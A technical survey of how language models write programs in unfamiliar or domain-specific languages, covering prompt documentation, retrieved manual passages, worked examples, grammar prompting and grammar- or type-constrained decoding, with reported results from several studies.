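In Python, `print(total)` says which value to print. In Brainfuck, the print command is a single dot, which outputs whatever memory cell the program currently points to. These two programs both add 3 and 2:

```
+++>++[<+>-]<.
+++>++[<+>-].
```

Both programs put 3 in the first cell, move right with `>` and put 2 in the second. The loop in brackets then moves the 2 into the first cell one unit at a time. The first program steps back with `<` and outputs 5. The second lacks that `<`, so it outputs the 0 left in the second cell. To notice the missing character, a reader has to follow the pointer through the whole program. An extra `<` would be easier to detect, because it would move the pointer off the left end of memory, which Sharma and Chopra's interpreter reports as an error.

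Widely used languages have milder versions of this. In the shell, `rm draft.txt` deletes a different file depending on which folder the last `cd` command switched to.

Sharma and Chopra inspected failed Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs and found that the models typically had the right general algorithm but made slips implementing it. In Brainfuck the pointer was one cell off, and in Befunge-98 execution left a branching point in the wrong direction. They did not count these slips separately, but in 35–60% of GPT-5.4's failures in the two languages, the program ran normally and gave a wrong answer.

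Experiments by Thimmaiah and colleagues show that tracking state over many steps is hard even when every variable has a name. Under the usual rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the final values of 99% of the short programs, but it listed every step and intermediate value correctly for only 32%. This is a strict test, because a single mistake made the whole list wrong. On the longer programs, the number of steps and the number of changes to variables were among the best predictors of failure. Removing the names probably makes tracking harder still, but no one has shown this with two languages that differ only in whether variables have names.

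### Which remedies can reach which errors

Syntax rules and compilers can deal with most forms borrowed from other languages and many invented names, because these mistakes are in the text of the program. They can't help with errors such as misusing R's `x[-1]` or misplacing a Brainfuck pointer, where the program is valid but does something unintended. Detecting those errors requires running the program and checking the result, which an agent may not be able to do safely if its commands send emails or delete files. Preventing such errors requires telling the model how the language differs from more familiar ones, or designing the language to differ less.

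A model's own review is a poor substitute for a compiler when the language has unusual rules. Marinov and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly judged 98–99% of short programs under the usual rules, but only 71–77% when operators had swapped meanings. On a set of medium-length programs, across all versions of the rules, it made 822 errors, and 695 of them were of the more dangerous kind, in which it accepted a program that should have failed.

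## Teaching a language in the prompt with documentation and examples

A model can write in a language absent from its training data if the prompt explains the language. This requires no access to the model's weights, and the designer can update the explanation whenever the language changes. How well it works depends on how closely the language resembles one the model was trained on, how large the language is, how hard the tasks are and how capable the model is.

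The three-line grammar of the office assistant's `SEND` and `MOVE` commands fits easily in a prompt, but for a larger language the builder has to choose what to include:

- a reference card of a page or two, with the main constructs and common mistakes
- a formal grammar
- worked examples, each with a request and a correct program
- passages that a search program retrieves from the manual for each task

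Grammars and worked examples both leave gaps. The grammar of the office language shows that a person's name can follow `SEND report.pdf TO`, but not whether the command emails the file or shares a link. A worked example, such as "Give Ben the budget" paired with `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben`, shows what the command is for, but not which other words could replace `ben`.

### Short guides

*LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested a short guide to Form, a DSL that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. Form differs from Python in several ways that can lead a model more familiar with Python to make mistakes. For example, it has no built-in function for differentiation, and a loop that repeats `Local F = F + 1` does not accumulate a sum unless a `.sort` command separates the iterations.

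Chargeishvili tested models on 100 open-ended tasks. Without documentation, none of them wrote a program that ran. When the prompt included the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide, 65% of GLM-5.3's programs ran, compared with 8–55% for five other large models.

Far fewer programs gave the expected result. The best score was 5.6%, but this is a lower bound because many instructions were too vague to determine a single answer. A fairer measure comes from 22 tasks that had one checkable answer and depended less on Form's peculiarities. On these tasks, the three largest models together succeeded in 24 of 66 attempts without the guide and 36 with it. The guide therefore improved correctness, but much less than it improved the share of programs that ran.

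A model's size was a poor predictor of whether it could use the guide. On the open-ended tasks, the guide raised the share of Qwen3-8B's programs that ran from 0% to 34%, while the newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B reached only 8% with the same guide.

### Retrieving passages for each task

Some manuals are too long to include in every prompt. The official documentation comes to about 100,000 tokens for Gleam and 600,000 for MoonBit. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that selects the relevant parts for each task:

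1. A helper model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a plan in ordinary language, with steps such as "sort the input list".
2. The helper turns each step into a question, such as "How to sort a list?"
3. A search program converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five passages of the manual with the most similar embeddings.
4. The helper summarises these passages. The questions and summaries then go into the prompt of the model that writes the program.

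On the hard tasks, the pipeline raised GPT-4o's pass@1 from 1.0% to 2.2% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 6.1% in MoonBit. It reduced syntax errors by only 9%. One likely reason is that the plan describes what the program should do, not how the language is written. The step "sort the input list" should lead to Gleam's sorting function, but no step would lead to a check of whether Gleam has a `return` statement.

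A model that doesn't know a language doesn't know what its manual calls things, which makes it hard to write good search queries. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*Bridging the Knowledge Void*, 2026) tried to get around this by letting stronger models explore the Cangjie documentation. In the simplest setup, the model wrote one query and received the five closest passages. Another setup allowed up to five rounds of searching. In the fullest setup, the model could also browse the manual by chapter, look up a data type by name and run code. The table shows the percentage of 155 HumanEval problems that each model solved.

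| Model | Task only | One search | Up to five searches | Browsing and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 40 | 47 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 46 | 53 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 59 | 66 | 82 |

DeepSeek and Qwen got most of their improvement from a single search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already use some Cangjie and improved less with the documentation, but it performed best in every setup.

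The last column combines better reading tools with the ability to test code. When Shen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-Max from running code but left it all the reading tools, its score fell from 74% to 54%, about the same as with repeated searches. Removing the search tool instead caused an equally large drop, so the model needed both the manual and a way to check that it had understood it.

These gains are much larger than those from the Gleam pipeline, but Shen and colleagues used newer models, easier problems and a different language, so the comparison doesn't show that their search method is better.

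### Worked examples

Giagnorio and colleagues also tried examples in place of documentation. For each task, they searched public Gleam or MoonBit code for the five functions most similar to the requested one and put them at the start of the prompt. The table shows pass@1 in percent for the best model in each language.

| Model and language | Problem set | Task only | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
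| GPT-4o, Gleam | HumanEval | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, Gleam | MBPP | 20.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o, Gleam | McEval-Hard | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini, MoonBit | HumanEval | 7.3 | 39 |
| o3-mini, MoonBit | MBPP | 15.0 | 46 |
| o3-mini, MoonBit | McEval-Hard | 1.1 | 12 |

Examples did better than retrieved documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons and reduced syntax errors by 15%. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that models learn an unfamiliar grammar more easily from code than from a manual, which may contain little code.

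The paper offers two reasons why examples helped more in MoonBit. The models had seen even less MoonBit than Gleam, so they had more to learn, and MoonBit's designers intended the language to suit AI. The first reason is not very convincing, because all four models did better on HumanEval in MoonBit than in Gleam without any help. A simpler possible explanation is that MoonBit accepts more of what models tend to write, including `return`, so there was less for the examples to correct. The errors that remained with examples are consistent with this. Most failures in Gleam were still syntax errors, while about two thirds of the OpenAI models' failures in MoonBit were crashes or wrong answers.

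A new or private language has no public code to search for examples. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, had a model produce the examples. The model attempted problems using documentation, people checked its solutions, and the correct ones went into later prompts. The researchers tested this method on four little-known languages, Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. With examples written by a DeepSeek model, accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on the study's own problems. In Minipy, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 51% to 65%.

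Sharma and Chopra found that examples helped with Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815 but hardly helped with Brainfuck and the other esoteric languages they tested. Their explanation is that the first four derive from Python and look nearly identical to it, so examples let a model reuse what it knows.

Pyth, a language for writing extremely short programs, resembles Python more in its operations than in its appearance. The Pyth program `sST` adds up the numbers from 1 to 10, which in Python would be `sum(range(1, 11))`. Once an example has shown that `s` means "sum", the model can use `s` wherever it would use a sum in Python. A Brainfuck example teaches less, because it shows how the pointer moves in one program, and the next program needs different moves.

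Designers can take advantage of this by building a language from familiar parts. *How a New DSL May Survive in the Era of LLMs* (Cotton, 2026) describes Web Pipe, an experimental DSL for web applications. Its programs contain pieces of SQL, JavaScript and other familiar languages. Web Pipe can generate a guide for coding agents, and with only this file, an agent built demo applications from single prompts. Cotton did not measure how often this worked, and calls the comparison with other DSLs "a bit unfair" because models already know the embedded languages. Models have also learned Anka, a small data-processing language, from a guide of about 100 lines.

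### Predicting the grammar first

Including a language's full formal grammar in the prompt doesn't necessarily help a model, even though a grammar is the most exact description of the syntax. *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* reports that putting the full grammar before the examples brought no improvement in preliminary tests. The paper then tried giving each example only the rules it needed, which a parser can find automatically by analysing the example program and keeping the rules it used.

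For a new request, the model first predicts which rules it will need and then writes a program that follows them. If the user of the office assistant asks it to send the budget to Ben, the model's output would be:

```
action ::= "SEND" file "TO" person
file   ::= "budget.xlsx"
person ::= "ben"

SEND budget.xlsx TO ben
```

Let G be the full grammar, y a program and L(G) the set of strings that G allows. A minimal grammar G[y] is a subset of the rules of G such that y is in L(G[y]) but would not be if any rule were removed. For a new request, the model searches for the most probable subset of rules, Ĝ ⊆ G, and then for the most probable program in L(Ĝ).

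The main experiments used OpenAI's Codex and 16 or 32 examples per prompt. On GeoQuery, where the model has to turn questions about US geography into database queries, 81.5% of the programs gave the right answer with ordinary examples and 87.5% with grammar prompting. Blocking every token that would break the predicted grammar raised this only to 88.9% and required about three times as many calls to the model, so most of the gain came from having the model choose its grammar rules before writing the program.

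When the researchers supplied the correct minimal grammar, accuracy reached 96.8%. They take the gap as a sign of how much accuracy could improve with better grammar prediction. But a correct minimal grammar also reveals much of the answer. In the office example, it allows only one sentence, `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben`.

Grammar prompting was most useful for operations that had no examples. The researchers removed eight functions from the GeoQuery examples but kept them in the full grammar included in the prompt. On questions that required these functions, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary prompting and 90.8% with grammar prompting. Someone building an agent faces a similar situation after adding a new command that is in the grammar but that no one has used yet.

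Grammar prompting helped less when the examples were well chosen. With the 32 examples most similar to each question, picked from a pool of 560, ordinary prompting reached 96.8% and grammar prompting 97.9%. Grammar prompting also did not improve results for SQL or regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which models already knew well. A current model may need less such help than Codex did, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

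*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) describes a structured language for writing prompts. A model converts ordinary instructions into this language. It is given the whole grammar but told to focus only on the rules for its current step. *DocCGen* (2024) retrieves documentation and extracts templates and rules that restrict what the model can write. For commands in Bash, a widely used shell language, the output matched the correct answers more closely than when the retrieved documentation was used only as text in the prompt.

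### The token cost of documentation

Every token in the prompt adds to the price and computation of each call. An agent that reads a 2,000-token guide at each of 20 steps processes 40,000 tokens of documentation. With MoonBit's full manual, it would process 12 million. Providers often charge less for text repeated from an earlier call, but the manual would still take up most of the space in the prompt. A short guide costs far less and can still help a lot, as one did for GPT-5 in Cangjie.

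A prompt can describe a language completely only if the language is small enough. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) used Isabelle, a language for computer-checked proofs, in an early test of learning from the prompt, partly because Isabelle has few enough keywords for a prompt to explain them all.

Coding agents often read a standing instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, at the start of every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. The developers' own files, which averaged 641 words, raised the success rate by 2.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and increased costs by 20–23%.

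The agents generally followed the files' instructions, which led them to explore and test more, so the length of the files accounted for only part of the extra cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a short, project-specific command may instead lower the total cost if it prevents failed attempts.

This result is weak evidence about guides to unfamiliar languages, because the agents already knew Python and could read the project's code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend instruction files for non-standard practices, and a private DSL has many of these. *SkillsBench* (2026) found the same pattern for "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. They helped most with specialised workflows and formats in which small mistakes cause failure, and helped less or did harm where the model already had strong knowledge.

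Skills vary widely in their effect on token use. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents with skills completed 69.6% of their tasks, 5.5 percentage points more than without them, and used about 34,000 fewer tokens per task. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested agents on 15 computer-security challenges, where the most detailed instructions took up 36,001 tokens and the minimal version took up 591. With the detailed instructions, the agents succeeded in four more of their 45 runs (8.9 percentage points), a difference that could be due to chance.

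## How grammar-constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

Documentation makes a model more likely to write syntactically valid code, but the model can still write a program that doesn't parse. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this by changing how the surrounding software picks each token, without changing the model. Every finished output then obeys the grammar, and under certain conditions no correct program becomes less likely. But the method can change which valid program the model writes, sometimes for the worse.

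### Masking one token at a time

The software runs an incremental parser, which reads the output as the model writes it and keeps track of its position in the grammar. Each new token takes four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The parser finds the tokens that keep the output completable, meaning that at least one legal program begins with the resulting text.
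3. The software masks all the other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send the budget to Ben, and the model has written `SEND budget.xlsx TO`. For what comes next, the model gives `ben` a probability of 0.70, `ana` 0.05, `archive` 0.15 and everything else 0.10. Only a person can follow `TO` in a `SEND` command, so the software masks everything except `ben` and `ana` and divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.75. The probability of `ben` rises to 0.93 and that of `ana` to 0.07, so `ben` is still 14 times as likely as `ana`.

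Two early systems, PICARD (2021) and Synchromesh (2022), worked this way. Both generated SQL, and Synchromesh also generated code in other languages. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster engine and reports that it raised the share of valid tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B from 62% to 100%. Without the mask, the model often added explanations around the code or used the wrong type of value. A limit on output length can still cut a program off, so the guarantee covers only outputs that the model finishes.

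### Tokens that do not match the grammar's symbols

A grammar uses symbols such as `SEND` and `archive`, while a model writes tokens, and their boundaries often differ. A tokenizer might split `archive` into `arch` and `ive`. After `TO arch`, the second symbol is still incomplete, but the software must already block every token that doesn't continue the word. One token can also cover several symbols. In JSON, for example, a token may contain both the quotation mark that ends a piece of text and the bracket that closes the object around it.

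XGrammar handles both cases by checking tokens byte by byte. It accepts context-free grammars, in which a rule such as `file ::= "report.pdf" | "budget.xlsx"` applies wherever `file` appears. It converts the grammar into a pushdown automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads input and uses a stack to track which rules it has started but not finished. When a JSON object opens inside another, the automaton puts a rule on the stack, and it takes the rule off when the inner object closes. A token is allowed if the automaton can read all its bytes from the current position.

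Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and checking all of them against a grammar at every step is slow. Dong and colleagues measured 66 milliseconds per step for a JSON grammar without optimisation, about ten times as long as the model took to generate a token in another test. Most tokens can be checked in advance because their validity depends only on the current position within a grammar rule. Tokens that finish the rule and continue into the one around it must be checked against the whole stack of unfinished rules. The JSON grammar had 1,134 such tokens, which further filtering reduced to 120. All the optimisations together cut the time per step to 0.018 milliseconds.

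Constrained decoding is more complicated for agents because each tool may have its own argument format. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write ordinary text until it produces the opening tag of a tool call, then switches to that tool's grammar. The engine computes masks when they are first needed and reuses them across tools that share parts of a format. It is available in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open models.

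OpenAI also lets paying developers supply a grammar of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the option for GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Function calling* guide covers its use with current models such as GPT-6 Astra. The developer writes either a regular expression or a context-free grammar in a notation called Lark. In Lark, the office assistant's language looks like this:

```
start: "SEND " FILE " TO " PERSON | "MOVE " FILE " TO " FOLDER
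FILE: "report.pdf" | "budget.xlsx"
PERSON: "ana" | "ben"
FOLDER: "archive" | "drafts"
```

The interface doesn't support all of Lark, and it may reject a grammar that is too complex. OpenAI also warns that a model constrained by an unfamiliar grammar can drift into long, repetitive outputs that are valid but wrong. It recommends tightening the grammar and explaining it in the tool's description, so the model still needs documentation even when a mask enforces the grammar.

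### Why a correct program does not become less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if certain conditions hold. Let *s* be a legal program made of the tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and let *p* be the model's original probabilities. At step *t*, let Zₜ be the total probability of all the tokens that the mask allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ:

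```
q(sₜ) = p(sₜ) / Zₜ
```

The probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

```
q(s) = p(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)
```

Each Zₜ is a sum of some of the model's probabilities, so it is greater than 0 and at most 1, and so is the product. Dividing p(s) by the product therefore raises the program's probability if the mask removes any token with positive probability along the way, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

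The proof compares two runs with the same prompt, output format and reasoning before the answer. If a developer also adds formatting instructions or stops the model from reasoning first, *p* changes and the result no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the apparent harm from constrained decoding to such changes. Constraining the reasoning as well can help or hurt, because the mask may block reasoning that would have led to the right answer.

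The grammar must also allow the correct program. If a developer forgets to list `budget.xlsx` in the grammar, the probability of sending it falls to zero. If several programs are correct, their combined probability cannot fall as long as the grammar allows them all.

The guarantee also holds when the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If the model would have written a correct, legal program without the mask, the mask removes none of that program's tokens, so the output stays the same.

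### How masking changes the choice between legal programs

The proof applies to every legal program, including wrong ones, and a wrong program may gain far more probability than the right one. Suppose the user again wants to send Ben the budget, but the model starts with `MOVE` with probability 0.6 and `SEND` with probability 0.4. It continues legally with probability 0.9 after `SEND` but only 0.1 after `MOVE`, because it usually writes `MOVE budget.xlsx TO ben`, which is illegal because Ben is not a folder.

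| Result | No mask | Masking | Discarding illegal outputs and trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal `SEND` command | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| Legal `MOVE` command | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| Illegal output | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Both verbs can begin a legal command, so the mask doesn't affect the first choice. After `MOVE`, it blocks `ben`, so the model has to name a folder. By the formula, the probability of the `SEND` command rises from 0.36 to 0.36/0.9 = 0.40, and that of the `MOVE` command rises from 0.06 to 0.06/0.1 = 0.60.

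For an agent, a valid but wrong command can be worse than a syntax error. Without the mask, 58% of the outputs do not parse, and the system can reject them before acting on them. With the mask, 60% of the time the assistant moves the budget to a folder that nobody mentioned. Discarding illegal outputs and retrying instead gives `SEND` a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%, and takes 2.4 attempts on average.

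The same thing happens in real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on a line of Python that should compute the rank of a matrix with PyTorch. The model assigned a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer has, 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. A mask that allows only existing functions lets the model begin with `matrix_`, because `matrix_power` starts that way too. The mask then blocks `rank`, which raises the probability of `matrix_power` to 58% and that of the correct function by less than one percentage point.

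This distortion matters most in unfamiliar languages. If nearly everything the model writes is already legal, every Zₜ is close to 1 and masking changes little. A model that knows a language poorly often begins with legal tokens whose likely continuations the grammar forbids.

### Correcting the distortion

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as sampling only legal programs while keeping the model's preferences among them. If one legal program is six times as likely as another without the mask, it should still be six times as likely with it. Discarding illegal outputs achieves this exactly, but it is very slow when legal outputs are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was asked for test files for the database SQLite, only 2 of 500 outputs obeyed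 the grammar.

To get the same result one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's original probability by the probability that the token leads to a legal program, which Park and colleagues call the expected future grammaticality, *c*. In the example, *c* is 0.1 after `MOVE` and 0.9 after `SEND`, so the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and `SEND` again gets 86%. Ordinary masking treats *c* as 1 whenever a legal ending exists, however unlikely. Computing *c* exactly is impractical for real languages because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

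Park and colleagues showed how large the error can be by prompting a model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a grammar, the model succeeded about 90% of the time. They imposed a grammar that allows only `00000` and the five-digit strings that start with 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, which forced it to write `00000`, and only 30% of its outputs ended in 1. This result is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because the grammar excludes most of the correct answers, such as `011`.

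Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates *c* from its earlier attempts. It begins with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask blocks along each path. In the office example, after one `MOVE` command it would have recorded that the mask blocked 90% of the probability on that path. It would then lower its estimate of *c* for `MOVE` from 1 to 0.1, which would raise the probability of `SEND` to 87% on the next attempt. After it had also generated a `SEND` command, that probability would be the correct 86%.

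Real grammars have far more paths. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length. On some of the problems Park and colleagues tested, the algorithm had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with one masked output and revise it repeatedly. In each round, their method cuts the output at a random point, generates a new ending under the mask, and decides whether to keep the new version. The decision rule favours outputs with higher probability under the model and corrects for how often masking produces each version. In the office example, a method that rewrites the whole command in each round would always replace a `MOVE` with a newly drawn `SEND`, but would replace a `SEND` with a newly drawn `MOVE` only one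 time in nine. The probability of `SEND` would rise from 40% to 61% after one round and 73% after two, and would approach 86% with further rounds. The model has to generate more text in every round.

AdapTrack backtracks within a single output. In the PyTorch example, 99.6% of the probability after `matrix_` goes to the missing function, so AdapTrack lowers the probability of starting with `matrix` from 60% to 0.6%. It then usually deletes that beginning and tries another.

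In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated sampling by estimating *c* in advance. They draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar and record which ones parse. They use these records to train a small statistical model that predicts, from the parser's current state and the next token, how likely the output is to end up legal. In the office language, it would learn that only about a tenth of outputs starting with `MOVE` end up legal. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

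On 12 of 14 small grammars for bit arithmetic, this method brought the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model closer to the model's own probabilities than masking did. Across all 14, it took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took over five times as long on average. With a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single query. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' method took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as Özgü and colleagues' method.

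All these corrections depend on the model's original probabilities being worth preserving. On one problem, Park and colleagues got 1,588 correct programs out of 2,000 with ASAp and 12 with masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs, compared with 363 for masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to write well under a given grammar, which moves the extra computation from generation to training.

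### What a context-free grammar cannot check

Even perfect sampling from a grammar can produce invented names unless the grammar lists every legal one, as the office grammar does. Such a list works only as long as the names stay the same while the model writes. Suppose the language also had a command for creating folders:

```
CREATE invoices
MOVE budget.xlsx TO invoices
```

If the grammar lists only `archive` and `drafts`, the mask blocks the second line, even though that line is correct. If the grammar allows any word as a folder, the model can write `MOVE budget.xlsx TO invoice` when no `invoice` folder exists.

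A context-free grammar can't require every name to match an earlier declaration when the choice of names is unlimited. A pushdown automaton could store the letters of `invoices` on its stack, but it would read them back in reverse, so it couldn't compare them with the same word later in the text. Such a grammar also can't check permissions or the user's intent.

### Grammars that change as the program grows

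In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve the problem of names with what they call decode-time grammars. The software keeps a list of the names that exist at each point in the program. When the model finishes `CREATE invoices`, the software adds `invoices` to the list. When the model then reaches the folder in a `MOVE` command, the software builds a new rule, `folder ::= "archive" | "drafts" | "invoices"`, and masks every token that doesn't fit it.

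A fixed set of grammars prepared in advance could not allow only the names a program has declared. Programs can declare unlimited combinations of names, so at least two combinations would have to share a grammar, which would then either allow an undeclared name or block a declared one. Synchromesh already used the text written so far to determine what could come next. The new system can also choose how strict the grammar is at each point, falling back on a looser one when it has no list of names. A strong model can write the grammar fragments from example programs, and a parser checks them before use.

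Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SQL; TileLang, a DSL for GPU programs; and P4, a language for processing network traffic. The table compares two grammars that are identical except that one accepts any name and the other accepts only existing names.

| Task and measure | Model | Any name | Existing names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileLang, compiles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 75% |
| TileLang, compiles | gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 83% |
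| TileLang, compiles | Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 67% |
| SQL, returns the right rows | Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 100% |
| P4, compiles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 100% |

All the failures with open names involved names that didn't exist. In TileLang, for instance, Qwen3-0.6B passed `ictensor_q_newQ` to a matrix multiplication, although the program had declared only `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`. The remaining TileLang failures with decode-time grammars had other causes. The samples were small, with 12 programs per model in TileLang and 8 in P4.

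The SQL result makes the benefit look larger than it is, because the grammar with open names did worse than no grammar. On 60 queries, Qwen3-0.6B got 70% right without a mask, 93% when the prompt listed the legal columns, and 90% when it could retry after errors. It got 100% right with the decode-time grammar, but in the published example the grammar also supplied the table name, so the model had less to write. In TileLang, removing the grammar did not help. On a harder task, none of Qwen3-0.6B's eight attempts compiled without a mask, while all eight compiled with the decode-time grammar.

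Larger models make this kind of mistake too. Without a mask, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 236 billion parameters, used incompatible forms from a related language in all of its first eight TileLang programs, including `T.Buffer` where TileLang has `T.Tensor`. With TileLang grammars, 19 of its 20 programs compiled and computed the right values. A mask can also catch errors that produce no message. In CMake, a language for building software, a misspelled variable silently becomes an empty string, so revising the program in response to error messages would not fix the mistake.

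The method suits agents because the names available to them change as they act. When Qwen3-0.6B had to switch to another branch of a software project, it chose an existing branch in all eight attempts with a decode-time grammar, and made up a branch name in all eight when the grammar allowed any name. The mask guarantees only that the branch exists, so the model could still choose the wrong one. Because of the extra work, the method generates 10.6–17.8% fewer tokens per second than XGrammar.

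## Whether grammar constraints and required formats raise or lower correctness

Masking cannot make a correct program less likely if the grammar allows that program and the prompt stays the same. But grammars often exclude valid programs, and people who add a mask usually change the prompt too. Measured effects on correctness therefore range from large gains to almost total failure. They depend mainly on how complete the grammar is, how capable the model is, how researchers score malformed answers, and whether the model can reason before the mask applies.

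### Enforcing type rules in TypeScript

A grammar checks only a program's syntax. The compiler for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which values have declared types, also rejects type errors, such as using a number where text belongs. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that 94% of the compilation errors six open models made in TypeScript were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. They therefore built a constrainer, the software that determines which tokens to block, that enforces types as well as syntax.

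Suppose a model has written this much of a program:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` takes text, but `num` is a number. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile. The constrainer tracks every variable's type and searches for operations that lead from the current type to the required one. Here it found `.toString()`, which turns a number into text, and blocked the comma. CodeLlama then wrote `num.toString()` and finished the program correctly.

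When the six models wrote new programs, type constraints removed 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Perfectly enforcing syntax alone would have removed 9% and 5%. Functional correctness rose much less. On average, pass@1 increased by a relative 3.5% for new programs, 5% for translations and 37% for repairs of programs that did not compile. For example, Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on new HumanEval programs. Generation took 39–52% longer with type constraints.

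The constrainer did not cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues simulated one that did. They kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only those that didn't compile, this time with constraints. A program that does not compile always fails its tests, so this procedure could raise a score but never lower it.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same constrainer on the same models but applied it to every program from the start. They ran each HumanEval problem ten times at three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The models did better without constraints in almost every comparison and never did significantly better with them. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

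Its programs even compiled less often with constraints (91%) than without (98%), partly because generation hit the time or length limit. CodeLlama's programs compiled slightly more often with constraints, but fewer were correct.

The constrainer rejected some valid programs. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints, it would have rejected 982. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, but the constrainer accepts only functions that already exist. In one HumanEval problem, which asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given number, Gemma normally called a helper named `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards. Under constraints, it got as far as `is` and then had to complete the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave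 wrong answers. In other attempts, the model repeated the same text until it reached a limit.

The two studies are compatible because Mündler and colleagues estimated what a complete constrainer would achieve, while Biagiola and colleagues measured what the existing one does. A builder can also use the first study's procedure unchanged, by letting the model write freely, compiling the result and turning on the constraints only if it fails to compile.

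Training the model to stay within the constrainer's limits helped only partly. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for every program the constrainer accepted. Its constrained score on HumanEval rose to 77.6%, still below the 82% it reached without constraints. The training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the gain on new problems may be smaller.

### Leaving out part of a language

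TypeScript is too complicated for a complete constrainer that works token by token, so Biagiola and colleagues used TOML to measure the effect of completeness. TOML is a format for configuration files with a simple grammar. Each of 100 tasks contained instructions and a description of the required fields, and the model had to write the matching file. The researchers compared a complete grammar with versions that each banned one feature. All the restricted grammars could still express the same data. One of them banned only the space before an equals sign:

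```
port = 8080      blocked
port= 8080       allowed
```

The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the correct one.

| Grammar | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

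The complete grammar raised the 2B model's score by 17 points (54%) and the 32B model's by 1 point (2.5%). The 2B model had a lot to gain because about 40% of its files were invalid without a grammar. The 80B model made almost no syntax errors and gained nothing.

When the grammar banned a single space, the 80B model's score fell by 97%, and nearly all its outputs hit the time or length limit. The same ban barely affected the 32B model. A larger model is therefore not necessarily less affected by an incomplete grammar, and it is hard to predict how much a score will fall without testing.

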